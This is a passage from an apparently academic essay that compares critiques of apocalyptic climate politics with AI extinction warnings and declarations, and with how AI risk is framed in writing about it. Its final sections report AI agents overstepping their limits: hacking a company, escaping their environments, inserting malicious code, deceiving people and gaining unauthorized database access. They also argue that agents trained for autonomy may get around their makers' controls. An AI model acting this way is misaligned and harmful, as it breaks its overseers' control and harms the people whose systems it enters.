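Later votes followed party lines. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate and 220 to 207 in the House, with no Republican votes. In July 2025 Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits in a wider budget law, which passed by 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House, with no Democratic votes. The United States has also twice left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which nearly every government sets its own emissions target. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

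Some followers of Mouffe think climate denial confirms her theory. Lievens and Kenis (2018), in *Social Constructivism and Beyond*, quote the political theorist Amanda Machin, who argues that the focus on consensus encourages "passionate climate change denial" because it lets people only agree or reject. This applies Mouffe's prediction that conflicts without a legitimate channel turn hostile. By that reasoning, denial should have been fiercer in Britain than in the United States, because the British press was more unanimous and British parties agreed for longer, but it was not. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, explain the difference better by connecting the American split with a broader polarization between the parties.

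They begin with Senator Rand Paul's remark, "It's anti-American and anti-freedom", which they take to sum up how conservatives saw cooperation with international climate efforts. For Paul, at least, climate policy did put the social order in question. The people who said so were defending the market, while the Democrats and their business allies were proposing a new market.

### Who pays for climate policy

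In France, a rise in fuel taxes set off the Yellow Vest protests in November 2018. The government defended the tax partly as a climate measure, but drivers in small towns with no train or bus had to pay it too. Protesters contrasted the elites' worry about the end of the world with their own worry about the end of the month. The government dropped the next increase in December. In Canada, the Conservatives campaigned for years against a consumer carbon charge. Mark Carney, a Liberal who had long supported carbon pricing, removed the charge from 1 April 2025, shortly before an election that he won.

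The British agreement broke down more slowly. The Conservatives wrote the target of net zero by 2050 into law in 2019. In March 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, said the country could not meet it, and in October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

The Yellow Vests are the best case for Mouffe's prediction. The tax was uniform, which hid how much more it burdened some people than others. No large party spoke for those people, and they organized outside the parties, sometimes violently. In Canada and Britain, however, parties fought over the issue in ordinary competition, which counts against the view that climate discourse keeps such conflict out of party politics. All three disputes were about who bears the cost of cutting emissions, one of the questions that Swyngedouw expects climate discourse to hide.

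### Protest at Copenhagen

The geographers Chatterton, Featherstone and Routledge (2012) made one of the earliest detailed objections to the account in *Articulating Climate Justice in Copenhagen*. They had taken part in the protests at the United Nations summit of December 2009, so they saw the events up close but also had a stake in the outcome. On 12 December, 100,000 people marched through the city to the conference centre. Many of them demanded "climate justice", which for the grassroots groups meant leaving fossil fuels in the ground, giving communities control over production, and making rich countries pay a climate debt to poor ones. More than 50,000 people attended a counter-summit, the Klimaforum, over two weeks, according to *The people's climate summit in Cochabamba*. In his speech to the official summit, the Venezuelan president, Hugo Chávez, quoted one of the movement's slogans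 about changing the system.

Chatterton and colleagues conclude that Swyngedouw pays too little attention to existing conflicts. They point to protests against the Canadian tar sands, the camps outside British power stations and a campaign against a biofuel project in the Philippines. They also think that he and the theorists he relies on look for politics mainly within the nation, and so overlook alliances of farmers and activists across borders. The protesters also disagreed among themselves about market remedies. Climate Justice Now!, a network of more than 160 organizations, rejected all carbon trading. This put it at odds with the larger Climate Action Network, whose members were working with the carbon markets.

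The three geographers accept that a "carbon consensus" exists, and give the example of 10:10, a British campaign that asked everyone to cut emissions by 10 percent in 2010. Hammond reports that the BBC asked its founder, the film-maker Franny Armstrong, whether the solution was basically "smashing capitalism". She answered that everybody should commit to the 10 percent, including businesses, the military and the monarchy. A week before the Copenhagen march, tens of thousands of people joined the Wave, a demonstration in London. In *An interview with geographer Erik Swyngedouw*, the interviewers suggested that the Wave had lent support to leaders to save the planet on everyone's behalf, and Swyngedouw agreed that it was very much consensual politics.

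His account therefore fits the Wave and 10:10 far better than it fits the Climate Justice Now! network. He was wrong to the extent that he took one part of the climate movement for the whole. The radical part had little influence on the outcome, though, since the official negotiators did not give up carbon markets.

Some activists already shared his view that the catastrophe has begun. In a 2015 essay, Cassegard finds that many recent protests drew on anger at present damage more than on fear of the future. His examples include resistance to pipelines and mines, indigenous peoples' defence of their land, and Japan's anti-nuclear movement after the Fukushima accident. These protesters could say who was causing the damage and where, which is harder for someone warning of a disaster that will strike everyone.

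The school strikes that Greta Thunberg began in August 2018 combine both tendencies. Pupils who could not vote used a labour movement tactic to claim a say in decisions that adults would otherwise make without them. This fits well with Rancière's idea of people who act as equals before anyone recognises them as equals. Yet the strikers' best-known demand was that politicians listen to the scientists, which gives authority to people whose say is already recognised.

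### The charge that the theory defines politics too narrowly

In *We Have Never Been "Post-political"* (2013), the geographer James McCarthy compares climate governance with American reforms of the Progressive Era, around 1900. Reformers tried to take forests, water and other resources out of politics by putting scientific agencies in charge. McCarthy judges this "an utter failure". Powerful interests gained influence in the agencies and eventually captured some of them, scientists brought their own politics to their work, and people on the land resisted the new rules or changed them in practice. Expert management of nature is therefore older than the post-Cold War condition that Swyngedouw describes, and it never removed political conflict.

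McCarthy's history is strong evidence against the claim that conflict ends, but weaker evidence against the claim that experts and officials hide it. When a mining company captures an agency, the struggle over the mine continues where the public can't easily see it, which is much of what Swyngedouw complains about. McCarthy also concedes that people in formal climate policy take capitalism almost completely for granted, and calls this "tremendously limiting politically".

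The urban researchers Ross Beveridge and Philippe Koch described a "post-political trap" in Swyngedouw's work on cities, which uses Rancière in the same way. They argue that if politics means only the rare moment when uncounted people disrupt the order, then council votes, tenants' campaigns and years of organizing all belong to the police order, and a researcher looking only for politics will overlook them. In a reply to critics, *What is (still) political about the city?* (2016), they add that Swyngedouw is inconsistent, because he follows Rancière in saying that politics can arise anywhere but locates it in squares, housing estates and campuses rather than parliaments and council chambers. As an alternative, they mention Hannah Arendt, who thought that established institutions were central to politics.

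They also ask whether the police order can itself give a part to those who have none, and how anyone could tell empirically when it has. Suppose a city council lets tenants decide by binding vote how to replace their gas heating. A follower of Rancière could call this a victory for equality or a new way of assigning tenants their place. The theory gives researchers no way to choose between the two.

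Defenders of the theory answer that they never denied that conflict exists. Davidson and Iveson (2017), in *Presupposing Democracy*, say that a post-political society may be full of critique and discontent. Davidson (2018) explains that Rancière reserves the word "politics" for a very particular type of social change, so not every social conflict counts as politics. The reply is consistent, but it has the drawback that readers who hear that climate change has become post-political will probably expect less conflict over it, when under this definition there may be just as much as before.

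### Swyngedouw's replies

Beveridge and Koch quote a 2009 article in which Swyngedouw wrote that consensual policymaking "announces the end of politics". He is more cautious in his reply to them, *Unlocking the mind-trap* (2017), where he argues that post-politicization changes the forms politics takes but does not end it, and that nobody can shut out the political completely. This agrees with his 2013 commentary, in which he allowed for disagreement over details.

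Swyngedouw has since turned to the activists themselves. In *El apocalipsis es decepcionante* ("The apocalypse is disappointing", 2021), he uses Lacan's psychoanalysis to distinguish two kinds of campaigner. The "hysteric" keeps questioning those in power and demanding that they change course. The "obsessive" works without rest to cut emissions, as if the climate would collapse the moment he stopped. Swyngedouw thinks both leave the existing order in place, because the hysteric looks to the powerful for rescue and the obsessive is too busy to challenge them. He says climate activism deserves support by every possible means, but he criticizes the beliefs behind much of it.

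Swyngedouw's 2022 paper on climate populism extends the original eight traits to eleven and applies the criticism to Extinction Rebellion and Youth for Climate. He writes that these movements attract the media and tell elites to listen to the scientists, but largely fail to steer policy towards deeper change. He points out that global carbon emissions rose by 65 percent between 1990 and 2018, despite the summits and new technologies. In his 2025 lecture on the "climate deadlock", as ECPS reported it, he described some activism as "impotent acting out" and said that people who take the climate crisis seriously must stop focusing on the climate. He gave AI as a new example of a problem being moved around without being solved, since companies are preparing to meet its rising demand for energy partly with nuclear power.

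Rising emissions show that climate policy has been too weak, but not why. Activists may have failed because they were unconsciously attached to the present order, as Swyngedouw thinks, or because they faced richer and better organized opponents. The American defeat of 2009 and 2010 suggests that opponents mattered a great deal. Swyngedouw's diagnosis is also very hard for activists to rebut, because he can take their denial as another symptom.

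### Could any observation refute the revised thesis?

Events since 2009 have refuted the original wording. The revised thesis is harder to refute, mainly because its supporters can interpret almost any event as support for it. They can describe a quiet parliament as consensus, a dispute over a tax as mere management, and a blockade as acting out.

Scholars who draw on Mouffe disagree about whether climate denial is political. The philosopher Gert Goeminne, whom Lievens and Kenis quote, called it "a symptomatic outburst of the political" in a depoliticized landscape. Lievens and Kenis think denial is itself depoliticizing. Many deniers object to government regulation, they argue, but dispute the temperature record instead of openly defending a free market, as though the right policy followed from the right science. The two readings cannot both be correct, and observers who disagree about whether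 a case is political can hardly use it to test a theory of politics.

Lievens and Kenis make the thesis testable by locating depoliticization in the belief that climate science directly dictates policy. Anyone can check a speech for this belief. A minister who says that the science requires a carbon price makes this mistake, and so does a denier who says that the tax must go because the sun causes warming. Someone who accepts the science and then argues for public ownership on grounds of fairness does not. Researchers could count how often speakers make the mistake over time. If it became rarer while warnings of catastrophe increased, that would count against the thesis.

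The claim that capitalism stays beyond dispute needs a similar standard. In the British election of December 2019, Labour, one of the two largest parties, promised as part of its climate programme to bring the energy networks and the supply businesses of the six largest energy companies into public ownership. It lost, with 32 percent of the vote, but it had put ownership before the voters in a year when alarm about the climate was unusually high. Swyngedouw could reply that Labour would have left most of the economy in private hands. He would then have to say in advance how much ownership must be at stake before a dispute counts. If only the abolition of capitalism is enough, the thesis merely observes that capitalism still exists, which can be explained without a theory of apocalypse.

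Swyngedouw's causal claim, that apocalyptic language displaces social conflict, can be tested by comparing periods. Hammond says that by 2019 the language of catastrophe dominated climate campaigning as never before. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency that May, and by one estimate 935 jurisdictions in 18 countries had done the same by August. The Yellow Vest protests, the largest school strikes and Labour's programme all date from the same period of about a year. The timing doesn't prove that alarm caused the conflicts, and the French protest had more to do with the price of diesel. But if fear had the effect Swyngedouw describes, that effect was too weak to suppress these conflicts.

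### Extinction Rebellion and "Beyond Politics"

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, is a hard case for the theory because it is both apocalyptic and disruptive. Its name refers to extinction, and its members blocked bridges and junctions in London, where police arrested more than 1,000 of them in April 2019. The movement demanded that the government tell the truth about the emergency, cut emissions to net zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly on climate and ecological justice and be led by its decisions. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. The movement called this third demand "Beyond Politics" and later "Decide Together".

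Hammond argues that the movement follows the same post-political logic as earlier alarmism, because it closes down debate and calls for urgent action. He also mentions about £50,000 in reported donations from hedge funds, some £500,000 from rich American philanthropists and investors, and the interest of the BBC and the Victoria and Albert Museum. The money is weak evidence, since donors can support a cause without setting its aims. His point about debate is only half right, because the second demand fixes a deadline in advance but the third is for a debate about how to meet it, among people who do not usually take part in such debates.

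Mouffe has theoretical reasons to like the blockades and dislike the assembly. The protesters named the government as their opponent, fought it without violence and accepted arrest, which is close to agonism. But an adversary in her sense also has a project to replace the existing one, and Extinction Rebellion declined to propose one. When a banner reading "Socialism or Extinction" appeared in 2020, the British organization publicly said it was not a socialist movement and trusted no single ideology, only people chosen by lot. An assembly chosen by lot resembles the deliberative democracy she criticizes, and it has no parties, so voters who dislike the result cannot vote anyone out.

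She could add that the movement underestimated the divisions among the people it wanted to save. In October 2019 two protesters climbed onto a rush-hour train at Canning Town, in a poorer part of east London, and angry commuters dragged them down.

Rancière's ideas are more favourable to the assembly. In "Ten Theses on Politics" he associates democracy with the drawing of lots, because a lottery ignores birth, wealth and expertise and so treats everyone as equally capable of governing. In this respect "Beyond Politics" is more radical than the school strikers' appeal to scientists. The way organizers choose members in practice fits his ideas less well. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK in June 2019. For its meetings in 2020, the organizers selected 108 people to match the country by age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and attitude to climate change.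 In Rancière's terms, a group chosen this way represents the population rather than the people. Parliament had also settled the question beforehand. The members were to advise on how to reach net zero by 2050. They were not invited to ask whether that date was right, and their advice did not bind the government.

Within these limits they still had to decide who should pay, and 80 percent of them supported taxes on flying that increase with how often and how far a person flies.

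In France, President Emmanuel Macron responded to the Yellow Vests with a similar convention of 150 citizens, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected several, and the government weakened others. Although the members had already done what the state had asked of them, they met again in February 2021 and gave the government's use of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

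## Humanity as the threatened party

The argument about AI starts with a threat that everyone shares and ends with humanity as a single threatened party whose members have no quarrel with one another. The best-known extinction warning is a good test of this step because it is only one sentence long.

### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the first signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.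 Professors from Chinese universities, a member of the US Congress, a former president of Estonia and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reported that McKibben had seen the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these dangers in time.

The 22-word sentence mentions no owner, cause or remedy. It doesn't use the word "humanity", though readers infer it. It presents AI as a source of danger without mentioning anyone who builds, buys or profits from it, and it doesn't say who should do the mitigating. It also doesn't specify whether the signatories fear a runaway system, a weapon or a war.

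The two comparisons have different political implications. Nobody usually starts a pandemic on purpose, and people facing a virus can plausibly think of themselves as on the same side. Nuclear war requires governments that own weapons and aim them at each other, so people who fear it fear other people. The signatories do not explain whether AI is more like a pandemic or nuclear war.

On its website, the Center for AI Safety lists each leading signatory as either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appear as scientists, although both run companies, and nobody on the list represents a trade union.

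Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organizers kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies. He said a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The organizers wrote in a preface that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Two months earlier, a longer open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but few people at the leading laboratories had signed it.

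This explanation partly supports the critics. The organizers got broad agreement by leaving out disputed points, and Meyer thought the lack of detail attracted company leaders because it committed them to nothing that could limit their options. But Hendrycks said openly that the signatories disagreed, and people can agree on one point without having the same interests. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers also called for action on the harms AI was already causing. Cheddar reported that Hendrycks saw no reason why society could not manage these "urgent, ongoing harms" while preparing for catastrophe. The signatories therefore assert a shared threat, but the idea of a humanity without internal conflict comes mostly from what they leave out.

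### Schmitt's suspicion and Mouffe's use of it

In *The Concept of the Political*, Carl Schmitt argues that humanity cannot be a political group by his friend-enemy test, because any enemy it had would still be human. Humanity therefore has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". A state that says it is fighting for humanity is still only one state, which has taken a universal word for itself and denied it to its opponent. Adapting a phrase of the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, Schmitt concludes that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He also thought such wars become especially cruel, because an enemy of humanity no longer counts as human.

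Schmitt's slogan is too broad even by his own account. He points out that in the eighteenth century, people used the idea of humanity to attack the aristocracy and its feudal privileges. People without power can therefore invoke humanity against the powerful without cheating. AI also creates a difficulty that Schmitt mentioned only in passing. If an AI system became hostile, humanity would have a nonhuman enemy on this planet and could in principle be a political group by his definition.

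Schmitt's remarks on protection apply better to AI. He held that whoever protects a people can demand its obedience and decide who its enemy is. He also asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organization, and rejected the answer that things would run themselves. An agency able to protect everyone from dangerous AI would need to inspect laboratories, control the supply of advanced chips and stop anyone who disobeyed. The people it protected would have good reason to ask who controlled it.

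Mouffe shares this suspicion. Smoleński writes in *Chantal Mouffe vs. Carl Schmitt* that the slogan about cheating serves to expose particular interests disguised as universal values. Mouffe herself warns about a dominant power that identifies its interests with those of humanity, and she expects such a power to treat all disagreement as an illegitimate challenge to its rational leadership.

Mouffe gives an example of how people unite by condemning others. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, the other fourteen EU governments imposed diplomatic sanctions before the new coalition had done anything objectionable. In her view, this gave the "good democrats" an outsider to unite against and let them avoid examining their own policies. If extinction warnings worked the same way, the outsiders would be people who doubt the danger or want to build faster. The organizers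 of the 2023 statement noted in their press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, but this mild reproach falls far short of treating Meta as an enemy of humanity.

### Lifeboats for the rich

Scholars of climate change have had a similar dispute. In "The Climate of History" (2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that warming forces people to think of themselves as a species, and that the crisis cannot be reduced to a story about capitalism. He wrote that the rich have no lifeboats in this crisis, unlike in economic ones, and cited drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California. He also expected climate change to worsen inequality, though, and to benefit some people for a time.

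Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, human ecologists at Lund University, replied in "The Geology of Mankind?" (2014) that the rich will have lifeboats as long as human societies exist on Earth. Hurricane Katrina affected black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans very differently, and a rising sea threatens Bangladesh far more than the Netherlands. They also objected to blaming the whole species for the damage. By their figures, the richest 7 percent of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions in the early twenty-first century, while the poorest 45 percent produced 7 percent.

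Malm and Hornborg are right about the warming that people now alive are likely to see. But their reply assumes that human societies continue, and extinction would end them. Chakrabarty's claim therefore fits extinction by AI better than it fits climate change, though it would not fit every AI catastrophe. An engineered disease, for example, might kill vast numbers of people but spare those who could afford a sealed shelter.

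Even if AI killed everyone, some people would also be more responsible than others. Nearly everyone in a rich country burns fossil fuel, whereas only a few companies train the most powerful AI models. Malm and Hornborg thought it was misleading to say that "the species" causes climate change or that "the species" suffers from it. If AI caused human extinction, the whole species would be the victim, but the people who caused it would be a much smaller group than the world's large emitters.

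Most of the potential victims have also not consented to the risk. Even people who pay for a chatbot have not agreed to a chance of extinction, let alone people who have never used one. A national vote would solve only part of this problem, because voters in one country would be accepting the risk for people everywhere else.

People also stand to gain very different amounts if AI goes well, which is why the shareholder and the translator in the AI Safety Board example accepted different odds. To see how far apart those odds could be, let *p* be the probability that AI kills everyone, *L* the loss a person attaches to that outcome, and *G* the gain they expect if it does not happen. For someone who considers only their own interests, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

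A company founder who expects a gain worth a quarter of *L* would accept any risk below 20 percent. An office worker who expects a gain worth one ninety-ninth of *L* would accept only a risk below 1 percent, and someone who expects to end up worse off even if AI is safe should accept none. These people can differ in this way even if they agree completely about how likely extinction is and how bad it would be. A patient whose disease AI might cure could accept a higher risk than a healthy billionaire, so the division need not be between rich and poor. The calculation leaves out concern for other people and future generations, which might make the founder more cautious.

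### Three possible outcomes

People are also unequally exposed to outcomes other than extinction. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of large-scale risk. They list loss of control, the concentration of power and economic harms, including greater wealth inequality, as separate categories, but do not judge which risks are plausible.

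Some people who warn of extinction make similar distinctions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes "authoritarian lock-in" among the sources of catastrophic risk, alongside failure to control AI systems. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for many years, so it is possible to warn of extinction without obscuring the danger of rule by a few.

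Any conflict over extinction has to take place beforehand, because nobody would be left afterward. Companies and investors who expect large gains from AI are in conflict with people who bear the risk and expect little in return. Halting development would create other opponents. Patients would wait longer for new treatments, and poorer countries might object that a halt preserved the lead of countries that already had powerful models. All these groups still share an interest in survival. In their press release, the organizers of the 2023 statement cited international cooperation against nuclear war as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons while remaining adversaries, so their cooperation did not require humanity to be free of conflict.

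Lasting rule by a small group would set the rulers against almost everyone else. Suppose the leaders of a government or company controlled AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials. Earlier rulers needed people for these jobs and had reason to fear they would refuse. Rancière's argument that a superior depends on inferiors who understand his orders would be much weaker if machines carried out the orders. Most citizens of the winning country, or employees of the winning company, would be among the ruled. The candidates for power would also be fighting one another until one of them won.

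This outcome also reveals an ambiguity in the definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If fifty people controlled the world's AI systems forever, humans would still be in charge, but nearly all of humanity would have lost control. A warning that is only about keeping AI under human control does not rule this out.

In the third outcome, AI remains safe and produces great wealth, but a small number of people own most of it. This would set owners of models, chips and data centres against people who live on wages or public benefits, and countries with a large AI industry against countries that have to buy its services. Most people might still be materially better off than today. At a G20 event in North Carolina in September 2026, as protesters demonstrated outside, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI would become expensive unless companies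 built much more infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Low prices would let more people use AI, but its owners would still decide how to develop it.

Mouffe would recognize this as a conflict between left and right. The losers could still change the arrangement through elections, courts and strikes. But if AI made their labour worthless, a strike would threaten nobody, and unequal abundance could gradually become lasting rule by the owners.

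Someone who cares about all three outcomes may still give priority to preventing extinction, because it cannot be reversed and would end every other struggle. But the choice of remedy affects all three. Keeping the most powerful models in a few hands might reduce the risk that one escapes control or that a terrorist uses it, but make lasting rule by a small group more likely. In August 2026, the heads of AI companies were promoting rival plans in Washington and disagreed about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the outcome of this dispute would help decide who gets access to the best models.

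### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 a much broader group made the word "human" central to a political programme. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed a closed meeting in New Orleans that January. About 90 people attended, including church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, counts 908 individual signatories and 313 organizations, though its lists repeat some names.

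The signatories include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed the declaration. Mustafa Suleyman, who headed Microsoft's AI business, signed it a few months after *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on that business's plans. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, not their exact wording, and the preamble carries only the institute's name.

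The declaration has 33 principles in five groups, one of which is about avoiding the concentration of power. The declaration opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts for AI corporations, and calls for the economic benefits of AI to be "shared broadly". It also calls for decisions about AI's role in work and society to have democratic support, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. It repeats the demand in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence for a ban on superintelligence development until scientists agree that it would be safe and the public supports it.

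The principles criticize "companies", "corporations" and "monopolies" without naming any, although the Future of Life Institute's PDF version ends with an unexplained link to "The Merge", a blog post by Altman. They still contain much more about causes and remedies than the 2023 statement did, but they do not specify who should own the most powerful models or how to share the benefits. The Project Liberty Institute, which signed the principles, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need further work.

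"Human" has two meanings in the declaration. When the declaration says that AI should "serve humanity, not the reverse", or that AI systems must not become legal persons, it contrasts humans with machines, and everyone is on the same side. But it also opposes companies racing to replace people, and an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Here "humanity" means one side in a conflict between people, as it did for the eighteenth-century opponents of the aristocracy. The declaration fits Mudde's definition of populism, a pure people against a corrupt elite, better than it fits Swyngedouw's climate populism, in which the enemy is a gas rather than a group of people.

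The name "pro-human" carries the danger that Schmitt and Mouffe described, because it suggests that opponents are against human beings. A researcher who wants to develop AI quickly to cure diseases has a legitimate cause, and someone who calls this position anti-human treats an adversary as an enemy.

The Future of Life Institute also presents its principles as having nearly universal support. In its *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 80 percent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The institute concluded that AI policy need not be a partisan issue. But the first option combined human control with limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy rights and corporate accountability, so respondents could not choose some of these and reject others. There was less agreement on a separate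 question about ownership, where 69 percent favoured preventing monopolies and sharing the benefits, while 16 percent thought that concentration was natural and that policy should not punish size.

The unions made their interests explicit. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added a statement asking for stronger labour rights, more collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI research and development. It also warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. None of the 33 principles mentions collective bargaining, so an employer such as Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, could sign the declaration without agreeing to collective bargaining.

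## Blaming the machine: carbon dioxide, AI systems and computing power

In Swyngedouw's account, carbon dioxide is both the intruder that people fear and the quantity that officials count. With AI, the two are separate. People who issue extinction warnings fear an AI system that acts on its own, while regulators count computing power, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Focusing on either could draw attention away from the people and institutions behind the danger.

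### Sentences in which AI is the actor

In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied how prominent technology commentators wrote about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They closely read 31 English-language texts, including blog posts, interviews, manifestos and papers, most of them from the following year. Enthusiasts for AI wrote 13, "catastrophists" wrote 10 and critics of both camps wrote five. The other three texts presented several views. The researchers compared the claims with AI research and asked what each way of writing implied for democratic politics.

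They group their findings under four themes. Under the anthropological theme, commentators compare human and machine intelligence and treat AI as a matter for humanity as a whole. Under the economic theme, enthusiasts take the value of market competition for granted, while catastrophists want regulation aimed at existential threats, which draws attention away from work and wages. The temporal theme covers change that seems fast and unavoidable. The agential theme covers who acts, and is the one relevant to the external enemy.

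Catastrophists especially describe AI as developing by itself and constantly about to escape, while people merely react to it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues call this "agency without responsibility". The sentence "The AI rejected her job application", for example, makes the machine the actor and leaves out the employer who bought the software and the programmers who wrote it. The political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, whom they quote on a similar case, says that the applicant is subject to the power of all these people as well as the machine's. In the catastrophists' account, people reappear later as regulators who bring AI under control, but nobody is held responsible for building it.

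One of their main examples is weaker than they suggest. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause described AI labs in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that "not even their creators" could reliably control. Readers can tell from this description who is responsible, because the labs are racing and the minds have creators. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which doesn't mention who makes AI, fits the criticism much better.

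Garibay-Petersen and colleagues chose their texts to represent different positions, so the study cannot show how common such sentences are. It also doesn't test whether the sentences make readers forget about the makers. They may not, since people can say that a car hit a cyclist and still ask who was driving.

### What academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the literature more systematically in *AI going rogue?*. On 27 September 2024, they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" in combination with AI. They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. Judging by the abstracts, 110 seemed relevant, and after reading these in full, they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet to examine how it defined AI and its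 risks, how it estimated when and how probably control would fail, and which material, economic and institutional conditions it discussed.

On the last question, Bareis and colleagues report that "almost no contribution" dealt adequately with such conditions. Most papers treated AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing, and few discussed investment, chips, server farms, ownership or the power of large technology companies. One exception was Leggett, who compared runaway AI to the corporate economy, a machine whose single goal is a return on capital. Another was Thorstad, who argued that limited resources and the laws of physics would slow AI's growth.

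This is better evidence than a hand-picked sample, but the researchers kept only papers mainly about existential risk, so they would have excluded a study of corporate power that mentioned extinction in passing. They also accept that critical authors seem to publish outside the journals these databases cover. Even in the papers they kept, omissions are hard to interpret. A physicist who measures how carbon dioxide absorbs heat has no reason to discuss who owns the oil companies, and the same may be true of a computer scientist who studies how to specify a machine's goals. The omission becomes a political problem if governments base their whole view of AI on papers like these.

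Bareis and colleagues are less reliable on American politics. They write that Vice President JD Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. But in a 2023 essay that Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote, Andreessen objected to shielding large AI companies from competition on the basis of "incorrect claims of AI risk". President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

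Another of their American examples is SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They cite it as a case of alarmism shaping policy. Yet by their own description, it would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. People who had publicly warned of extinction tried to make the companies legally responsible, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the external-enemy claim were true.

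### An enemy with aims of its own

Carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of what people want and can't adapt to avoid a tax, but an AI system can be an agent in the modest sense that it pursues a goal over many steps and changes its method when something blocks it. Bareis and colleagues rightly criticize papers that assume machines will become sentient, but this kind of agency doesn't require consciousness, and a program that gets past a security check does the same damage whether or not it is conscious.

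Garibay-Petersen and colleagues doubted that AI was close to acting like an agent, but they relied largely on tests of GPT-4 and other models of its time, and that evidence is now out of date. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Uuk reports that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to cases that summer of AI agents escaping their environment, inserting malicious code and deceiving people. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases.

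Making the machine the subject of a sentence can therefore be misleading or accurate, depending on the case. "The software rejected the application" is misleading because it leaves out the employer, who bought the software to do that. Human decisions would not fully explain why an agent broke into another company's systems against its makers' wishes. But people still trained the agent, gave it tools and decided how closely to watch it. Stan's phrase "OpenAI's rogue agent" conveys both the agent's role and the company's.

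Real agency in an AI system does not excuse its makers, and may make them more responsible. Someone who keeps a tiger has to build a stronger fence than someone who keeps a sheep, because the tiger may want to get out. A company could still try to use the system's independence as an excuse, and critics would then have a good case against it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not accept that the machines alone were to blame for safety incidents. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about them, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports (Uuk, 2026).

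Swyngedouw's argument can hold even though the enemy is real. He objects that people treat excess carbon dioxide as an intrusion when the economy produces it in the ordinary course of business. A similar argument, which he does not make, could be made about AI. Customers will pay more for an agent that can finish a long task without help, which requires finding ways around obstacles. A company that trains for this ability may also get a system that finds ways around the company's own controls. On this view, the machine has aims of its own, and commercial pressure is part of the reason it has them. The two explanations are compatible, but a warning that mentions only the machine's aims leaves out the commercial pressure, which the public could change.

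### How the law counts computing power

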